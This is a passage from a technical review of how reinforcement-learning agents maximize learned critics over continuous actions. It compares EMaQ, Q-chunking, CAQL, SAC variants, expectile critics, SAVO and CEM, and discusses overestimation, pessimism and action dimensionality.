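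Softening the maximum didn't help much either. On HalfCheetah, Ghasemipour and colleagues replaced the maximum in the target with an average that gave more weight to candidates with higher values. They tried ten degrees of softness, but on the medium-expert data only three gave some improvement, and only at N = 25.

### When the proposals stray from the data

A generative model sometimes proposes actions unlike anything in its training data. Increasing N strengthens the maximization, but it also makes it more likely that at least one candidate is such an action. In the first version of *EMaQ*, Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020) expected small values of N to help because a badly overvalued action would then enter fewer of the updates, so its effect would partly average out.

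EMaQ did much worse with a VAE in place of the interval-based model, and its returns never rose steadily with N, even though the two models imitated the data almost equally well. A model's rare mistakes matter much more in best-of-N, which can pick the strangest of 400 samples, than in imitation, which uses one typical sample.

Ghasemipour and colleagues analyze a deliberately bad case. Let p be the probability that a proposed action resembles the data, and suppose the critic always gives every other action the highest possible value. The target then contains a genuine estimate of future reward only if all N candidates resemble the data, which happens with probability pᴺ. The effective discount factor therefore falls from γ to γpᴺ. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.99, the effective discount factor is 0.94 at N = 5, 0.36 at N = 100 and 0.02 at N = 400, so an agent with the largest N would hardly plan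 beyond the next step.

If p is similar in all states, the false values raise all targets by similar amounts, and the main harm is this short-sightedness. If p varies, the agent will also favor states where the generative model makes more mistakes. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that increasing γ might help on the large mazes, where the reward is many steps away, but they didn't test this.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with In-sample Q-Learning* takes a stricter approach by avoiding sampling altogether and never evaluating the critic on unseen actions during training. It trains a second network to estimate the value of the best available actions in a state, using only critic values of actions in the dataset. The loss for this network penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. The final policy then imitates the data, with more weight on actions that did better than expected.

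### Flow models and action chunks

Later work uses more expressive generative models and applies best-of-N to action chunks, short sequences of actions that a robot carries out without reconsidering. Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, call their version Q-chunking, or QC. Its proposals come from a flow model trained to imitate the data, which refines random noise into actions as many VLAs do. The critic scores whole chunks of h actions, with h = 5 in most experiments, and the target is

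y = r₀ + γr₁ + ⋯ + γʰ⁻¹rₕ₋₁ + γʰ Q(s′, a*),

where s′ is the state after the chunk and a* is the best of N proposed chunks. QC uses the same N in the targets and when acting. Each update carries value information back over h steps, and the target contains one maximization for every h steps instead of one for every step.

Restricting the candidates is arguably more important when each one is a chunk of actions. A chunk of five actions for a seven-joint arm contains 35 numbers, and most combinations of values would produce jerky or useless movements that no dataset covers.

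Best-of-N limits how far the agent can depart from the generative model, even if the critic is completely wrong. An action can be selected only if the model proposes it, so N draws can make it at most N times as likely as it was under the model. Li and colleagues use a related bound on the KL divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The divergence is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.8 for N = 5 and 2.5 for N = 32. For large N, this bound grows logarithmically, so doubling N loosens it only a little.

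Li and colleagues tested four closely related methods on 25 simulated manipulation tasks. The agents first trained for a million steps on stored data and then for another million while collecting their own. The trained actors were also penalized for departing from the flow model.

| Method | Maximizer | Success after offline training | Success after online training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQL, single actions | trained actor | 37% | 58% |
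| BFN, single actions | best-of-N | 51% | 63% |
| QC-FQL, chunks | trained actor | 38% | 86% |
| QC, chunks | best-of-N | 52% | 86% |

Best-of-N did better than the actor after offline training, with or without chunks. Once the agents could collect data, chunks mattered much more than the choice of maximizer. The actor's penalty and the choice of N restrict actions in different ways, so the offline difference may reflect the kind of restriction as well as how well each method maximizes.

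Other results from the same study support restricting the candidates. Chunks helped the restricted methods, but RLPD, which trains an actor without a penalty for leaving the data, succeeded on 67% of attempts with single actions and 61% with chunks. However, RLPD's actor outputs a Gaussian distribution, and it often did badly even when Li and colleagues added an imitation penalty. They think a Gaussian can't represent the varied behavior in the data. As in EMaQ, restricting the agent to the data works only if the model of the data is good.

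Critic errors still mattered among the restricted candidates. On one stacking task, using ten critics instead of two improved both QC and BFN.

*Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares QC at N = 32 with QC-FQL on other tasks. Best-of-N beat the trained actor in every environment, for example 72% to 47% in a giant maze and 42% to 33% at moving four cubes. The paper's own method, which adapts chunk length, scored 72% and 52% on these tasks while generating only one chunk per decision. Because the comparison uses only one value of N, it can't show whether 32 candidates were too many or too few.

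Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VGAS*, apply the idea to VLAs. They observed that a VLA trained on only five demonstrations of a task usually reaches for the correct object but often misses slightly. VGAS applies best-of-N to the VLA's chunks and trains its critic with EMaQ's target, adapted to chunks, so the critic estimates the value of the same best-of-N choice the robot will later make. Xu and colleagues report higher success rates than with imitation alone or standard offline methods.

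Restricting the candidates to familiar actions can't separate a grasp that succeeds from one that misses by a centimeter if both resemble the demonstrations. Many offline methods lower the critic's values for all unfamiliar actions, and Xu and colleagues argue that with so few demonstrations this brings the values of near misses closer together, which makes them harder to rank. VGAS instead trains the critic to prefer chunks closer to the demonstrated one, while keeping its values near the usual training targets. This should help if the demonstrations are good, but it could lower the value of a better movement that the demonstrator never tried.

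### Losing rare good actions

The main drawback of staying close to the data is that the best action may be rare or absent there. If the generative model proposes good actions with probability p, at least one appears among N candidates with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. A 95% chance of finding one requires 59 candidates when p is 5%, 299 when it is 1% and about 3,000 when it is 0.1%. If p is zero, no number of candidates is enough. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) make the same objection in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, where they say that strict limits on the policy prevent it from becoming optimal.

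How serious this is depends on the data. Random data cover the whole action range, so the restriction excluded almost nothing on HalfCheetah's random dataset, but data from a single competent demonstrator cover much less. EMaQ's failure on the larger mazes may be an example of this problem, since Conservative Q-Learning, which lowers the critic's values for unfamiliar actions instead of excluding them, did better there. But EMaQ's short-sightedness could also explain the failure, and EMaQ beat Conservative Q-Learning on the kitchen tasks and small mazes.

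BCQ and EXPO both let a small actor adjust the proposals, which makes nearby actions available without thousands of samples. However, the adjustments can bring back the original problem. On the small mazes, BCQ's returns approached EMaQ's and then fell sharply with further training, while EMaQ stayed stable for twice as many updates, even with 50 to 200 candidates. Ghasemipour and colleagues think the adjustments may be the cause. If so, using many unadjusted candidates was safer than using fewer that an actor could adjust toward higher Q-values.

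Zhang and colleagues allow small departures from the data but choose them cautiously. For each training target, their method moves the policy's action a short distance in the direction that most increases a pessimistic estimate, the average of two critics' values minus a multiple of their disagreement. With the multiple they use, this estimate equals the smaller value. The method can reach actions outside the data but tends to avoid those on which the critics disagree. It doesn't protect against mistakes that both critics share, which are likely when they learn from the same data.

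An agent that can collect new data has less reason to accept the restriction, because it can test whether a rare action is good. When Ghasemipour and colleagues used EMaQ online, they flattened the generative model's distribution so that unusual actions appeared more often. They also added a bonus for actions on which the critics disagreed, although in offline learning such disagreement is a reason to avoid an action. With 200 candidates per decision, this version was competitive with SAC.

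## What happens when the same learner gets a stronger maximizer

Most comparisons of maximizers also change something else, such as the critic's form or how the agent explores. EMaQ's sweeps over N vary only the maximizer, but they only test candidate actions that resemble stored data. Two early studies come closest to changing only the maximizer in an agent that collects its own data. Ryu and colleagues ran one Q-learner with three search methods, and Marino and colleagues gave SAC an actor that optimizes more thoroughly than usual.

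### One Q-learner with three searches

In CAQL, a designer can use exact search (the mixed-integer program), gradient ascent or CEM without changing the rest of the algorithm. The exact solver needed a median of 84 milliseconds for one state on Hopper, about 900 times as long as gradient ascent, so Ryu and colleagues used a small critic, with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, and shortened episodes from the usual 1,000 steps to 200. On the larger robots they also narrowed the range of allowed actions, which makes the exact problem faster to solve. They tested 14 combinations of system and action range, with 32 settings of the learning rates and exploration noise and ten random seeds per setting.

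The search supplied a′ for the training targets by maximizing the current critic, and a lagged copy of the critic evaluated a′, as in Double DQN. A small actor, rather than the search, chose the agent's actions during both data collection and the tests. The actor learned from the maximum values that the search had found. The experiment therefore mainly tests stronger maximization in the targets.

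The table gives average returns for Hopper with its full action range and for the four larger robots. "±0.25" means each action can range from −0.25 to 0.25. The first three columns of returns use each method's best setting, and the last three average over all 32 settings.

| Task | Exact, best | Gradient, best | CEM, best | Exact, all | Gradient, all | CEM, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper ±1 | 460 | 428 | 417 | 352 | 252 | 242 |
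| Walker2d ±0.25 | 276 | 286 | 284 | 248 | 214 | 207 |
| Walker2d ±0.5 | 289 | 296 | 305 | 213 | 210 | 209 |
| HalfCheetah ±0.25 | 395 | 337 | 339 | 341 | 234 | 240 |
| HalfCheetah ±0.5 | 719 | 736 | 687 | 395 | 436 | 378 |
| Ant ±0.1 | 402 | 406 | 378 | 319 | 328 | 296 |
| Ant ±0.25 | 413 | 443 | 451 | 362 | 389 | 393 |
| Humanoid ±0.1 | 406 | 432 | 397 | 327 | 235 | 228 |
| Humanoid ±0.25 | 460 | 623 | 530 | 267 | 364 | 309 |

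With the best settings, exact search had the highest return of the three on all six Pendulum and Hopper tasks, but on only one of the eight tasks with larger robots.

Many of these differences are small compared with the noise. On Hopper ±1, the standard deviations were about 150 for all three searches. If they reflect differences between the ten seeds, exact search led gradient ascent by only half a standard error. In later experiments, Ryu and colleagues ran gradient ascent twice on this task with what appear to be identical settings and got returns of 415 and 371, a larger difference than exact search's lead. The deficit of 163 on Humanoid ±0.25 is harder to dismiss because it is about 2.4 standard errors, but one such result among 14 tasks could still be chance.

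The averages over all settings are better evidence because each covers 320 runs. They show the same contrast much more clearly, with exact search 101 points ahead of gradient ascent on Hopper ±1 and 97 points behind on Humanoid ±0.25. They also measure how well each search does when nobody has tuned the learner for it, which is a slightly different quantity.

On each of the four larger robots, exact search did worse relative to gradient ascent when the action range was widened. Its lead fell from 34 points to 4 on Walker2d, and its leads of 107 on HalfCheetah and 91 on Humanoid became deficits of 40 and 97. On Ant, its deficit grew from 8 to 27. This is what one would expect if exact search were finding the critic's errors, because a wider range gives the critic more to represent and the search more poorly known actions to choose from. On Hopper, however, exact search kept a lead of 82 to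 110 points at every range.

### Was the small critic to blame?

Ryu and colleagues similarly speculate that the critic was too small to model the harder tasks accurately, and that finding the true maximum of an inaccurate critic "impedes learning". This is plausible because a state and action together contain 14 numbers on Hopper and 393 on Humanoid, and in both cases the critic passed them through a layer of only 32 units. DDPG, whose actor maximizes only locally, also beat exact search on Ant ±0.25 and both Humanoid tasks, though it differs from CAQL in other ways.

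But the study doesn't directly test the conjecture. Its appendix reports returns and solver times. It doesn't compare the critic's values with the agent's actual returns, or report how far gradient ascent and CEM fell short of the exact maximum. Ryu and colleagues did train larger critics, with up to 400 and 300 units, on standard-length episodes, but only with gradient ascent.

Another of their experiments shows that inflated targets harm this learner. They replaced the search with a formula that gives an upper bound on the critic's maximum, so every target was at least as high as it would have been with an exact search. Returns fell on all six tasks, including from 849 to 407 on HalfCheetah and from 703 to 333 on Humanoid. This makes overestimation a credible explanation, but it doesn't establish that exact search caused enough overestimation to matter.

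Exact search may also have done badly partly because the agent didn't act on its results, which is the mismatch that Herzog and colleagues warned about with CEM. Each update to CAQL's actor follows the critic's slope, with a step proportional to the actor's remaining gap. The actor can therefore stay on a lower peak while exact search keeps using the value of a distant, higher peak in the targets. If the higher peak is false, the agent will rarely try the action there and discover the mistake. Gradient ascent is less likely to reach such a peak.

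### Searching more precisely as the critic improves

Ryu and colleagues also varied the strength of a single maximizer. Their method, dynamic tolerance, stops a search once another step would raise the critic value by less than a tolerance, which at training step t is

tolerance = (average absolute training error) × k₁ × k₂ᵗ.

The training error is the difference between the critic's value for a stored action and its target. Computing the real target would require the search that the tolerance controls, so the algorithm uses the actor's action as a′ when it computes this error. The constant k₁ scales the tolerance, and k₂ is slightly below 1, so the factor k₂ᵗ shrinks with each training step t. With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0.999, an average error of 2 at the start gives a tolerance of 2. If the error has fallen to 0.5 after 5,000 steps, the tolerance is about 0.003.

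Tightening the tolerance was originally meant to save computation. To see how it affects returns, Ryu and colleagues compared gradient ascent with one step, with 200 steps, and with a tolerance that tightened from three starting levels. They again report each method at its best settings.

| Task | 1 step | 200 steps | Tightening tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 360 | 371 | 441–460 |
| Walker2d | 282 | 274 | 282–309 |
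| HalfCheetah | 729 | 838 | 864–897 |
| Ant | 421 | 373 | 364–429 |
| Humanoid | 500 | 690 | 690–716 |

A single step was clearly too few on HalfCheetah and Humanoid. On Ant it scored higher than 200 steps, but the score is misleading because the return dropped sharply after its peak and learning never settled. With the tightening tolerance, the maximizer took between 45 and 141 steps on average. Its score, averaged over the three starting levels, was higher than with 200 steps on every task, though only slightly on Pendulum.

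None of these gains is convincing on its own. The best result on HalfCheetah is only about one standard error above the result for 200 steps, and picking the best of three starting levels favors the schedule. The consistency across tasks is stronger evidence. However, the gains may not come from searching harder later in training. In the main experiment, gradient ascent with at most 20 steps scored 428 on Hopper, well above the 371 for 200 steps, so stopping early throughout training may provide part of the benefit.

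When the tolerance tightened over the course of training, exact search achieved higher returns on four of five tasks, for example 475 instead of 406 on Humanoid ±0.1, and the solver was faster on all five. On the fifth task, Humanoid ±0.25, the return fell from 460 to 410. This fits poorly with the conjecture about small critics, because exact search had done worst there relative to gradient ascent. If excessive precision had been the problem, relaxing it should have helped most on that task. But none of the five changes in return exceeds about one standard error, and the solver still searched precisely later in training.

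### An actor that revises its output

SAC's actor outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each action dimension in one pass. Marino and colleagues replaced it with a network that revises these numbers several times before the agent acts, a method they call iterative amortized policy optimization.

Let λ stand for the means and standard deviations. The iterative actor starts with every mean at 0 and every standard deviation at 1. It then computes the slope of SAC's objective, the critic value plus the bonus for randomness, with respect to λ. The network receives the state, the current λ and this slope, and outputs proposed values δ and weights ω between 0 and 1. The new values are

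λ ← ωλ + (1 − ω)δ.

If the current mean is 0.2, the network outputs 0.8 and ω is 0.75, the new mean is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. The actor normally repeats this five times.

The iterative actor still amortizes maximization, because its network learns over many states how to use the critic's slope. An ordinary actor uses that slope only during training, whereas the iterative actor also uses it when choosing an action. It needs few revisions because it has learned how far to move. Adam and CEM took more than ten times as many iterations to reach a comparable objective value.

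Marino and colleagues tested the actor on standard simulated robots with five seeds, and it matched or beat SAC's ordinary actor on all of them. They also varied the number of revisions while keeping the type of actor the same, which is a better test of maximizer strength. On HalfCheetah, training with one, two and five revisions gave successively higher returns and smaller estimated amortization gaps. The other robots generally showed the same trend. On Walker2d, however, even one revision beat the ordinary actor, and the advantage of two or five over one was slight and mostly disappeared later in training.

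Part of the iterative actor's advantage comes from trying a wider variety of actions. In some states the critic has several high peaks, and repeated runs of the iterative actor can end on different ones. To separate this effect from that of stronger maximization, Marino and colleagues gave an ordinary actor a more flexible distribution that can have several peaks. This actor matched the iterative one on Hopper and Walker2d but not on HalfCheetah. Better exploration may therefore explain much of the gain on the first two, while HalfCheetah provides the best evidence that closer maximization itself helped.

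### How much pessimism a stronger maximizer needs

The iterative actor also made the critic less accurate. Marino and colleagues took 100 state-action pairs from a random policy. At intervals during training, they compared the critic's values for these pairs with the returns from starting at each pair and following the current actor. With SAC's usual targets, the critic overestimated more when trained with the iterative actor than with the ordinary one. The iterative actor's behavior also changed faster.

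The test used pairs from a random policy, so it measures how far inflated values had spread to arbitrary actions. The error at the actions the actor chose could be larger, because the actor selects for high values, or smaller, because the agent collects its data on those actions.

SAC's usual targets take the smaller of two critics' values. Marino and colleagues write this in a form that allows other degrees of pessimism:

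value = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − β |Q₁ − Q₂|/2.

The target uses the average of the two critics' values minus β times half their difference. With β = 1, this equals the smaller value, and a larger β gives a value lower than either critic's. If the critics give 10 and 12, for example, the target uses 10 at β = 1, 9.5 at β = 1.5 and 8.5 at β = 2.5. When Marino and colleagues raised β to 2.5, the iterative actor's critic overestimated less and its behavior became more stable.

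A simple model shows why a stronger maximizer calls for a larger β. Suppose N actions are equally good, both critics have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, and the maximizer picks the action with the highest average value. The error of the average has standard deviation σ/√2. Selection therefore raises it by 0.71σm, where m is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. Half the difference between the critics averages 0.56σ, whichever action wins. The expected error of the value in the target is

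0.71σm − 0.56σβ,

which is zero when β is about 1.25m. The usual β = 1 cancels the bias when the maximizer chooses among about three actions, and β = 2.5 cancels it for about 25. Real errors are correlated, so these numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect.

Too much pessimism also hurts. Marino and colleagues used β = 2.5 on most robots but 1.5 on Hopper. They attribute a poor Hopper result with a larger critic to leaving β at 2.5. During data collection, they went back to β = 1 so as not to discourage the agent from trying uncertain actions.

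The ordinary actor kept β = 1 everywhere. Marino and colleagues say they did not find higher values helpful for it, but they give no returns for those trials and don't say which values or robots they tried. They also chose the better of two critic networks separately for each actor and task. On HalfCheetah, the ordinary actor got the larger critic and the iterative actor got the smaller one, while on Walker2d it was the other way around. The main comparison is therefore between two separately tuned systems, which is reasonable for showing that a method works but less useful for isolating the effect of the maximizer than the comparison between one, two and five revisions.

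Stronger maximization thus raised both the critic's error and the agent's return, and pessimism shifted the balance between them. CAQL's targets used a single critic with a lagged copy, so there was no β to raise when switching to exact search. Its bad results on Humanoid may therefore come from using exact search without extra pessimism, rather than from exact search in general.

### Later tests with more capable learners

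Oren, van der Vaart and colleagues ran probably the cleanest later version of this experiment in *Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms* (2024). They started from TD3, which already has the clipped double estimate, and strengthened only the maximization in the training targets. At each update, their program copies the actor, gives the copy several extra gradient steps to increase the critic's estimate, uses the copy's actions as a′ and then discards it. The actor that controls the agent learns at its normal pace.

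On simulated robots from the DeepMind control suite, with ten seeds, returns increased with the number of extra steps. The targets also grew, as expected if the extra steps find actions with higher critic values. Overestimation increased too on hopper-stand, where a one-legged robot has to balance. On hopper-hop, where the same robot has to hop forward, overestimation could not account for all of the improvement, which is good evidence that at least some of the additional critic value was real.

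Extra gradient steps start from the actor's output and stay fairly close to it. Oren and colleagues also tried best-of-64 with candidates drawn around the actor's output, and saw similar gains in most environments. Neither method searches the whole action range as CAQL's exact solver does, so the results support moderately stronger maximization around a trained actor but don't show how a global search would affect a modern critic.

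A third version uses an expectile loss instead of search. Ordinary training penalizes positive and negative errors equally, so the critic learns the average of its targets. The expectile loss multiplies the squared error by τ when the critic is too low and by 1 − τ when it is too high. If half the targets are 0 and half are 1, the critic learns the value τ, so raising τ from 0.5 to 0.9 raises its estimate from 0.5 to 0.9. When the targets differ because the actor proposes different actions, a high τ makes the critic learn values close to those of the best proposals. Oren and colleagues found that TD3's returns rose as they increased τ to 0.8 and then fell.

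*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) measures the same effect in SAC. The critics had two hidden layers of 256 units each, compared with CAQL's 32 and 16, and the test covered ten locomotion tasks with ten seeds each. The maximum return was 1,000.

| τ | 0.5 (ordinary SAC) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 658 | 714 | 731 | 683 | 588 | 365 |

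The confidence intervals are narrow enough to show that both the rise and the fall in return are real. Unlike the CAQL study, this one also compared the critic's values with actual returns, and it found that the bias grew as τ increased. At τ = 0.7, the critic was therefore more biased than ordinary SAC's, but the agent still got a higher return. By τ = 0.95, its return was little more than half of SAC's.

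The bias may even have contributed to the early gains by increasing exploration. Shortly after training began, the actor's actions were more varied at τ = 0.7 than in ordinary SAC, and more varied still at τ = 0.9.

These results are some evidence against the idea that a larger critic would make very strong maximization safe, because critics much larger than CAQL's still failed at high τ. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the expectile loss can't distinguish a good action from a lucky outcome, so in an unpredictable environment it inflates values for a reason unrelated to maximization. The learner also takes roughly a maximum over the actions its actor proposes, whereas CAQL's exact solver maximizes over every allowed action.

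The 2025 study's method starts with τ at 0.9 and lowers it steadily to 0.5 by the end of training. This raised the average return to 746, and the critic's final bias was about the same as ordinary SAC's. The schedule runs in the opposite direction to CAQL's dynamic tolerance, which makes the search loose at first and more precise later. Ryu and colleagues designed CAQL's schedule to avoid wasting effort on a critic that was still inaccurate. The 2025 schedule is meant to spread high values quickly and encourage exploration while there is still time to correct the errors, then remove the bias once the actor has mostly settled. Neither study tested the other's direction, so it is unclear whether one is better.

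Timing may matter less than the total amount of maximization, since both schedules maximize less strongly on average than the strongest fixed setting in the same experiment. A fixed τ of 0.7 scored 731 and a schedule that lowered τ from 0.95 scored 736, with overlapping confidence intervals. In the 2025 study, keeping τ high for longer before lowering it reduced the return to 695. The schedule's clearer advantage is that it tolerates a starting τ that is too high, since a τ fixed at 0.95 scored only 365.

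## How much actors lose by missing the critic's maximum

A maximizer that misses some of the actions the critic overrates also misses some good actions, which may reduce return more than the critic's errors would have. An actor's loss depends largely on the critic's shape. It seems small on standard locomotion tasks but can be severe when good actions lie far apart with bad ones between them.

### How an actor gets stuck

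In the gripper example, the critic has a peak of 0.60 at −4 centimeters and a higher one of 0.90 at 5. Suppose early training leaves the actor's output for this state at −4. The critic's slope there is zero, so this state's updates stop moving the actor, and the optimization gap stays at 0.30. Exploration noise doesn't help. TD3's usual noise, scaled to this range, has a standard deviation of 1 centimeter, and the bottom of the valley between the peaks is 4.4 centimeters away, so the robot tries an action beyond the valley about five times in a million steps. Even then, only the critic learns from the result, because the actor's update still follows the slope at −4. Updates from similar states may eventually move the actor's output across the valley, since all states share the actor's weights, but this isn't guaranteed.

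*Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* (Jain, Kosaka and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the critic's local optima with those that arise in training a neural network's weights, which rarely cause serious trouble. A network has so many weights that training can usually find a way around a bad solution. An action has only a few dimensions, and the task determines where the critic's peaks and valleys lie, so a larger actor doesn't remove a valley. Korkmaz and colleagues cite the actor's tendency to get stuck in local optima as a reason to do without one. Q3C earns higher average returns than TD3 on tasks with restricted actions, which is consistent with their argument.

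### Several actors and a flattened critic

SAVO, the algorithm that Jain and colleagues propose, usually trains three actors, and each later one looks for something better than the earlier ones found:

1. The first actor climbs the critic's slope, as in TD3, and proposes an action a₀.
2. The second actor climbs a surrogate critic, max(Q(s, a), Q(s, a₀)), which is flat wherever the critic's value is below its value for a₀. This actor proposes a₁.
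3. The third actor climbs a surrogate whose floor is the higher of Q(s, a₀) and Q(s, a₁), and proposes a₂.
4. The agent takes the proposal with the highest critic value.

Raising the floor removes every peak below it, leaves the higher peaks unchanged and creates no new ones, so each surrogate has no more peaks than the one before. In the gripper example, if a₀ is −4, the floor is 0.60. The lower peak disappears, and the surrogate rises above the floor only between about 3.7 and 6.3 centimeters. An actor that starts in that interval climbs to the best action at 5. But the interval covers only 13% of the range, and the surrogate is flat outside it, so an actor that starts there has no gradient to follow.

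SAVO therefore replaces each surrogate with a smooth network trained to match the exact surrogate at the best of the proposals and at the new actor's own proposal. The network tends to slope upwards towards actions with high values, so it can guide an actor across the flat region. The proof about the number of peaks applies only to the exact surrogates. Jain and colleagues plot examples from tasks with one-dimensional actions, and in these the learned surrogates have fewer peaks than the critic.

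SAVO also uses the best proposal as a′ in the training targets and as the action taken when collecting data, so it strengthens the maximizer in all three places. It keeps TD3's clipped double estimate but drops the noise TD3 adds to the target action, since neighboring actions in these tasks can have very different values.

Training more actors may not be enough. Sharon, Dey and Zhang warn in *Deterministic Policy Gradients in the Era of Soft RL* (2026) that actors trained on the same critic can all reach the same peak. In their one-dimensional demonstration, DDPG, TD3 and SAC settled on a peak that wasn't the highest. They add a term that pushes the actors' outputs apart, and the resulting algorithm matched or beat TD3 on nine simulated tasks.

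### What SAVO gained

Jain and colleagues tested SAVO on seven tasks whose critics should have many peaks, with ten seeds each. Four used simulated robots with restricted actions, as in the tests of Q3C. On Hopper and Walker2d, a forbidden action produces no torque, and on the two pendulum tasks it pushes the cart to the left. The other three tasks had discrete actions. In one, the agent chose moves and tools in a grid world. In the other two, it recommended items to simulated users, and one of these tasks was based on real movie data. In all three discrete tasks, the actor outputs a point in a space of action characteristics and the program takes the nearest real action, so the critic's value can jump wherever the nearest action changes.

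The alternatives included TD3 with one actor, three candidates sampled around the actor's output, three independently trained actors, CEM, and two versions of a method that trains its actor on the best of its own samples. SAVO had the best overall results. Sampling around the actor beat plain TD3 on the discrete tasks but did worse than SAVO. SAVO kept its lead when the recommender had 100,000 or 500,000 items.

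Most of these results appear only as learning curves, but Jain and colleagues report return and time per action for three versions of increasing size on a simulated robot. The return rose from 1,108 to 2,927 to 3,517, while the time to produce an action rose from 0.062 to 0.088 to 0.122 seconds. In other tests, the benefit of adding actors was large at first and then leveled off.

SAVO outperformed CEM, but this result is less informative because the paper's list of settings omits CEM's number of samples and rounds, so it is hard to tell how thorough CEM's search was. SAVO clearly takes less compute, since it scores only three proposals with the critic, far fewer than CEM usually needs. The sampling baseline was certainly weak, with only three candidates.

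In another experiment, Jain and colleagues separated the actor's failures from the critic's by removing the two additional actors from a trained SAVO agent without changing the critic. The return fell substantially, so the remaining actor was missing actions that were better in reality as well as in the critic's estimate. But the critic had learned from data that all three actors helped to collect, which gave the agent many chances to discover that an apparent peak was false. The experiment therefore shows how much weak maximization reduces return when the critic is well trained. Early in learning, the balance between the actor's failures and the critic's could be different.

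Two other remedies didn't reliably help. Periodically resetting TD3's networks, which can undo behavior learned early in training, brought no improvement in the grid world. SAC, which uses a stochastic actor, did better than TD3 on some restricted tasks and worse on others, so stochastic actors can also get stuck below the critic's maximum.

On ordinary Hopper, Walker2d and pendulum tasks, SAVO did no better than the alternatives. Jain and colleagues plotted the critic's values for 10,000 actions and found a broad region of high values with a clear path uphill on ordinary Hopper, but many separate peaks on restricted Hopper. An actor that climbs locally may be good enough for the tasks on which researchers most often compare these algorithms. Marino and colleagues also found small gaps at evaluation on such tasks. SAVO did learn faster than TD3 on three tasks with a simulated hand, where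 the actions are unrestricted but a small change can make a grasp fail.

### When a higher critic value is no improvement

Jain and colleagues argue that SAVO's choice is at least as good as the first actor's, because the agent takes the proposal with the highest critic value. They rely on the policy improvement theorem. If a new policy chooses, in every state, an action whose true value under the old policy is at least as high as that of the old policy's action, then the new policy's return is at least as high as the old policy's from every state.

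The theorem requires true values, but the agent has only the critic's estimates. Suppose the critic is never wrong by more than ε in either direction. When the agent switches from a₀ to a proposal a₁,

T(s, a₁) − T(s, a₀) ≥ Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₀) − 2ε.

The switch is certain to help only if it raises the critic value by more than 2ε, but SAVO switches for any increase. In the worst case, each switch loses nearly 2ε, and the losses add up to nearly 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the new policy's return could be nearly 20 lower than the old one's.

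The accompanying convergence theorem states that this form of policy iteration reaches the optimal policy when there are finitely many states and the values are exact. The proof in the appendix shows only that the process converges to some policy, whose actions it describes as local maxima of the critic.

Flattening the critic can also direct a later actor towards an error. In the earlier example with a narrow false peak at 0.9, the first actor finds the best action, 0. The exact surrogate is then flat everywhere except at the false peak, so that peak is the only maximum left for the second actor to find. If the second actor finds it, the agent switches from an action worth 1 to one worth about 0.19.

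Jain and colleagues didn't measure overestimation, so it is unclear how often SAVO made such switches. They define the optimization gap but don't report its size for any method. The returns are indirect evidence that the actions with higher critic values were mostly better on their tasks, since an agent that mainly found critic errors would not have done so much better than TD3.

The tasks also suited methods that trust the critic's sharp peaks, because a tiny change in an action can switch a robot's torques on or off. SAVO did worse when Jain and colleagues restored TD3's noise in the targets, which protects against narrow false peaks. On a task where the true values change smoothly, such peaks would more likely be errors.

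### Sampling weakens as dimensions are added

CEM and best-of-N can search the whole action range, while an actor climbs from one point. With many dimensions, however, a fixed number of samples covers very little of that range. If a good region spans a fifth of the range along each axis, it fills 0.2^d of a d-dimensional action space.

| Action dimensions | Share of the space | Chance that 64 random actions include a hit | Random actions for a 95% chance of a hit |
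|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | almost 100% | 14 |
| 2 | 4% | 93% | 74 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10% | about 1,900 |
| 7 | 0.001% | 0.08% | about 230,000 |
| 17 | about 10⁻¹² of the whole | about 10⁻¹⁰ | about 2 trillion |

The grasping problems where CEM did well have roughly four action dimensions, a typical robot arm has seven, and the simulated humanoid has 17.

Sampling can be a poor maximizer even when the critic has only one smooth peak. If each action dimension runs from −1 to 1 and the critic's value falls with the squared distance from a peak at the center, the best of 64 random actions in one dimension is on average about 0.015 from the peak. In 17 dimensions, it is still off by about 0.4 in a typical dimension, compared with 0.58 for a single random action. An actor that follows the critic's gradient improves all 17 dimensions at once and can get very close to the peak, so replacing it with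 best-of-64 sampling over the whole range would weaken the maximization.

CEM's repeated rounds help but don't fully solve the problem. In *Learning Probabilistic Multi-Modal Actor Models for Vision-Based Robotic Grasping*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2019) tested CEM on an artificial task with no critic error. They placed ten targets at random in a space of one to six dimensions, with every coordinate between 0 and 1. An action's value depended only on its distance to the nearest target, and the action succeeded if it landed within r of that target. CEM drew 100 samples per round and kept the best ten.

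The average number of rounds before the first success grew exponentially with the number of dimensions and quickly as r shrank. With r = 0.03, some searches still hadn't found a successful action after 50 rounds, or 5,000 samples. The test used exact values, which helped CEM. At a distance of 0.5 from the nearest target, the value is around 10⁻⁶⁰, but CEM could still rank distant actions by how close they were to a target. In a learned critic, even tiny errors would hide such differences.

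Yan and colleagues say that a trained actor could find a target in a single round by drawing 100 samples from its learned distribution and taking the most probable one. But they acknowledge that the space of possible target layouts also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the actor needs more training.

CEM performed well on real robot arms, where actions had four dimensions. Yan and colleagues trained an actor to imitate successful grasps and tested each method in six runs of 210 attempts. CEM, with three rounds of 64 samples, succeeded 78.7% of the time and the actor alone 76.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. When the actor proposed 64 grasps and the critic picked the best one, success rose to 82.8%, about 2.6 standard errors above CEM. The combined method scored a third as many candidates as CEM but drew them from a more promising part of the action space.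 Without a comparison of the critic values that the two methods reached, it is unclear whether the actor's proposals helped by including better grasps or by excluding ones the critic overvalued.

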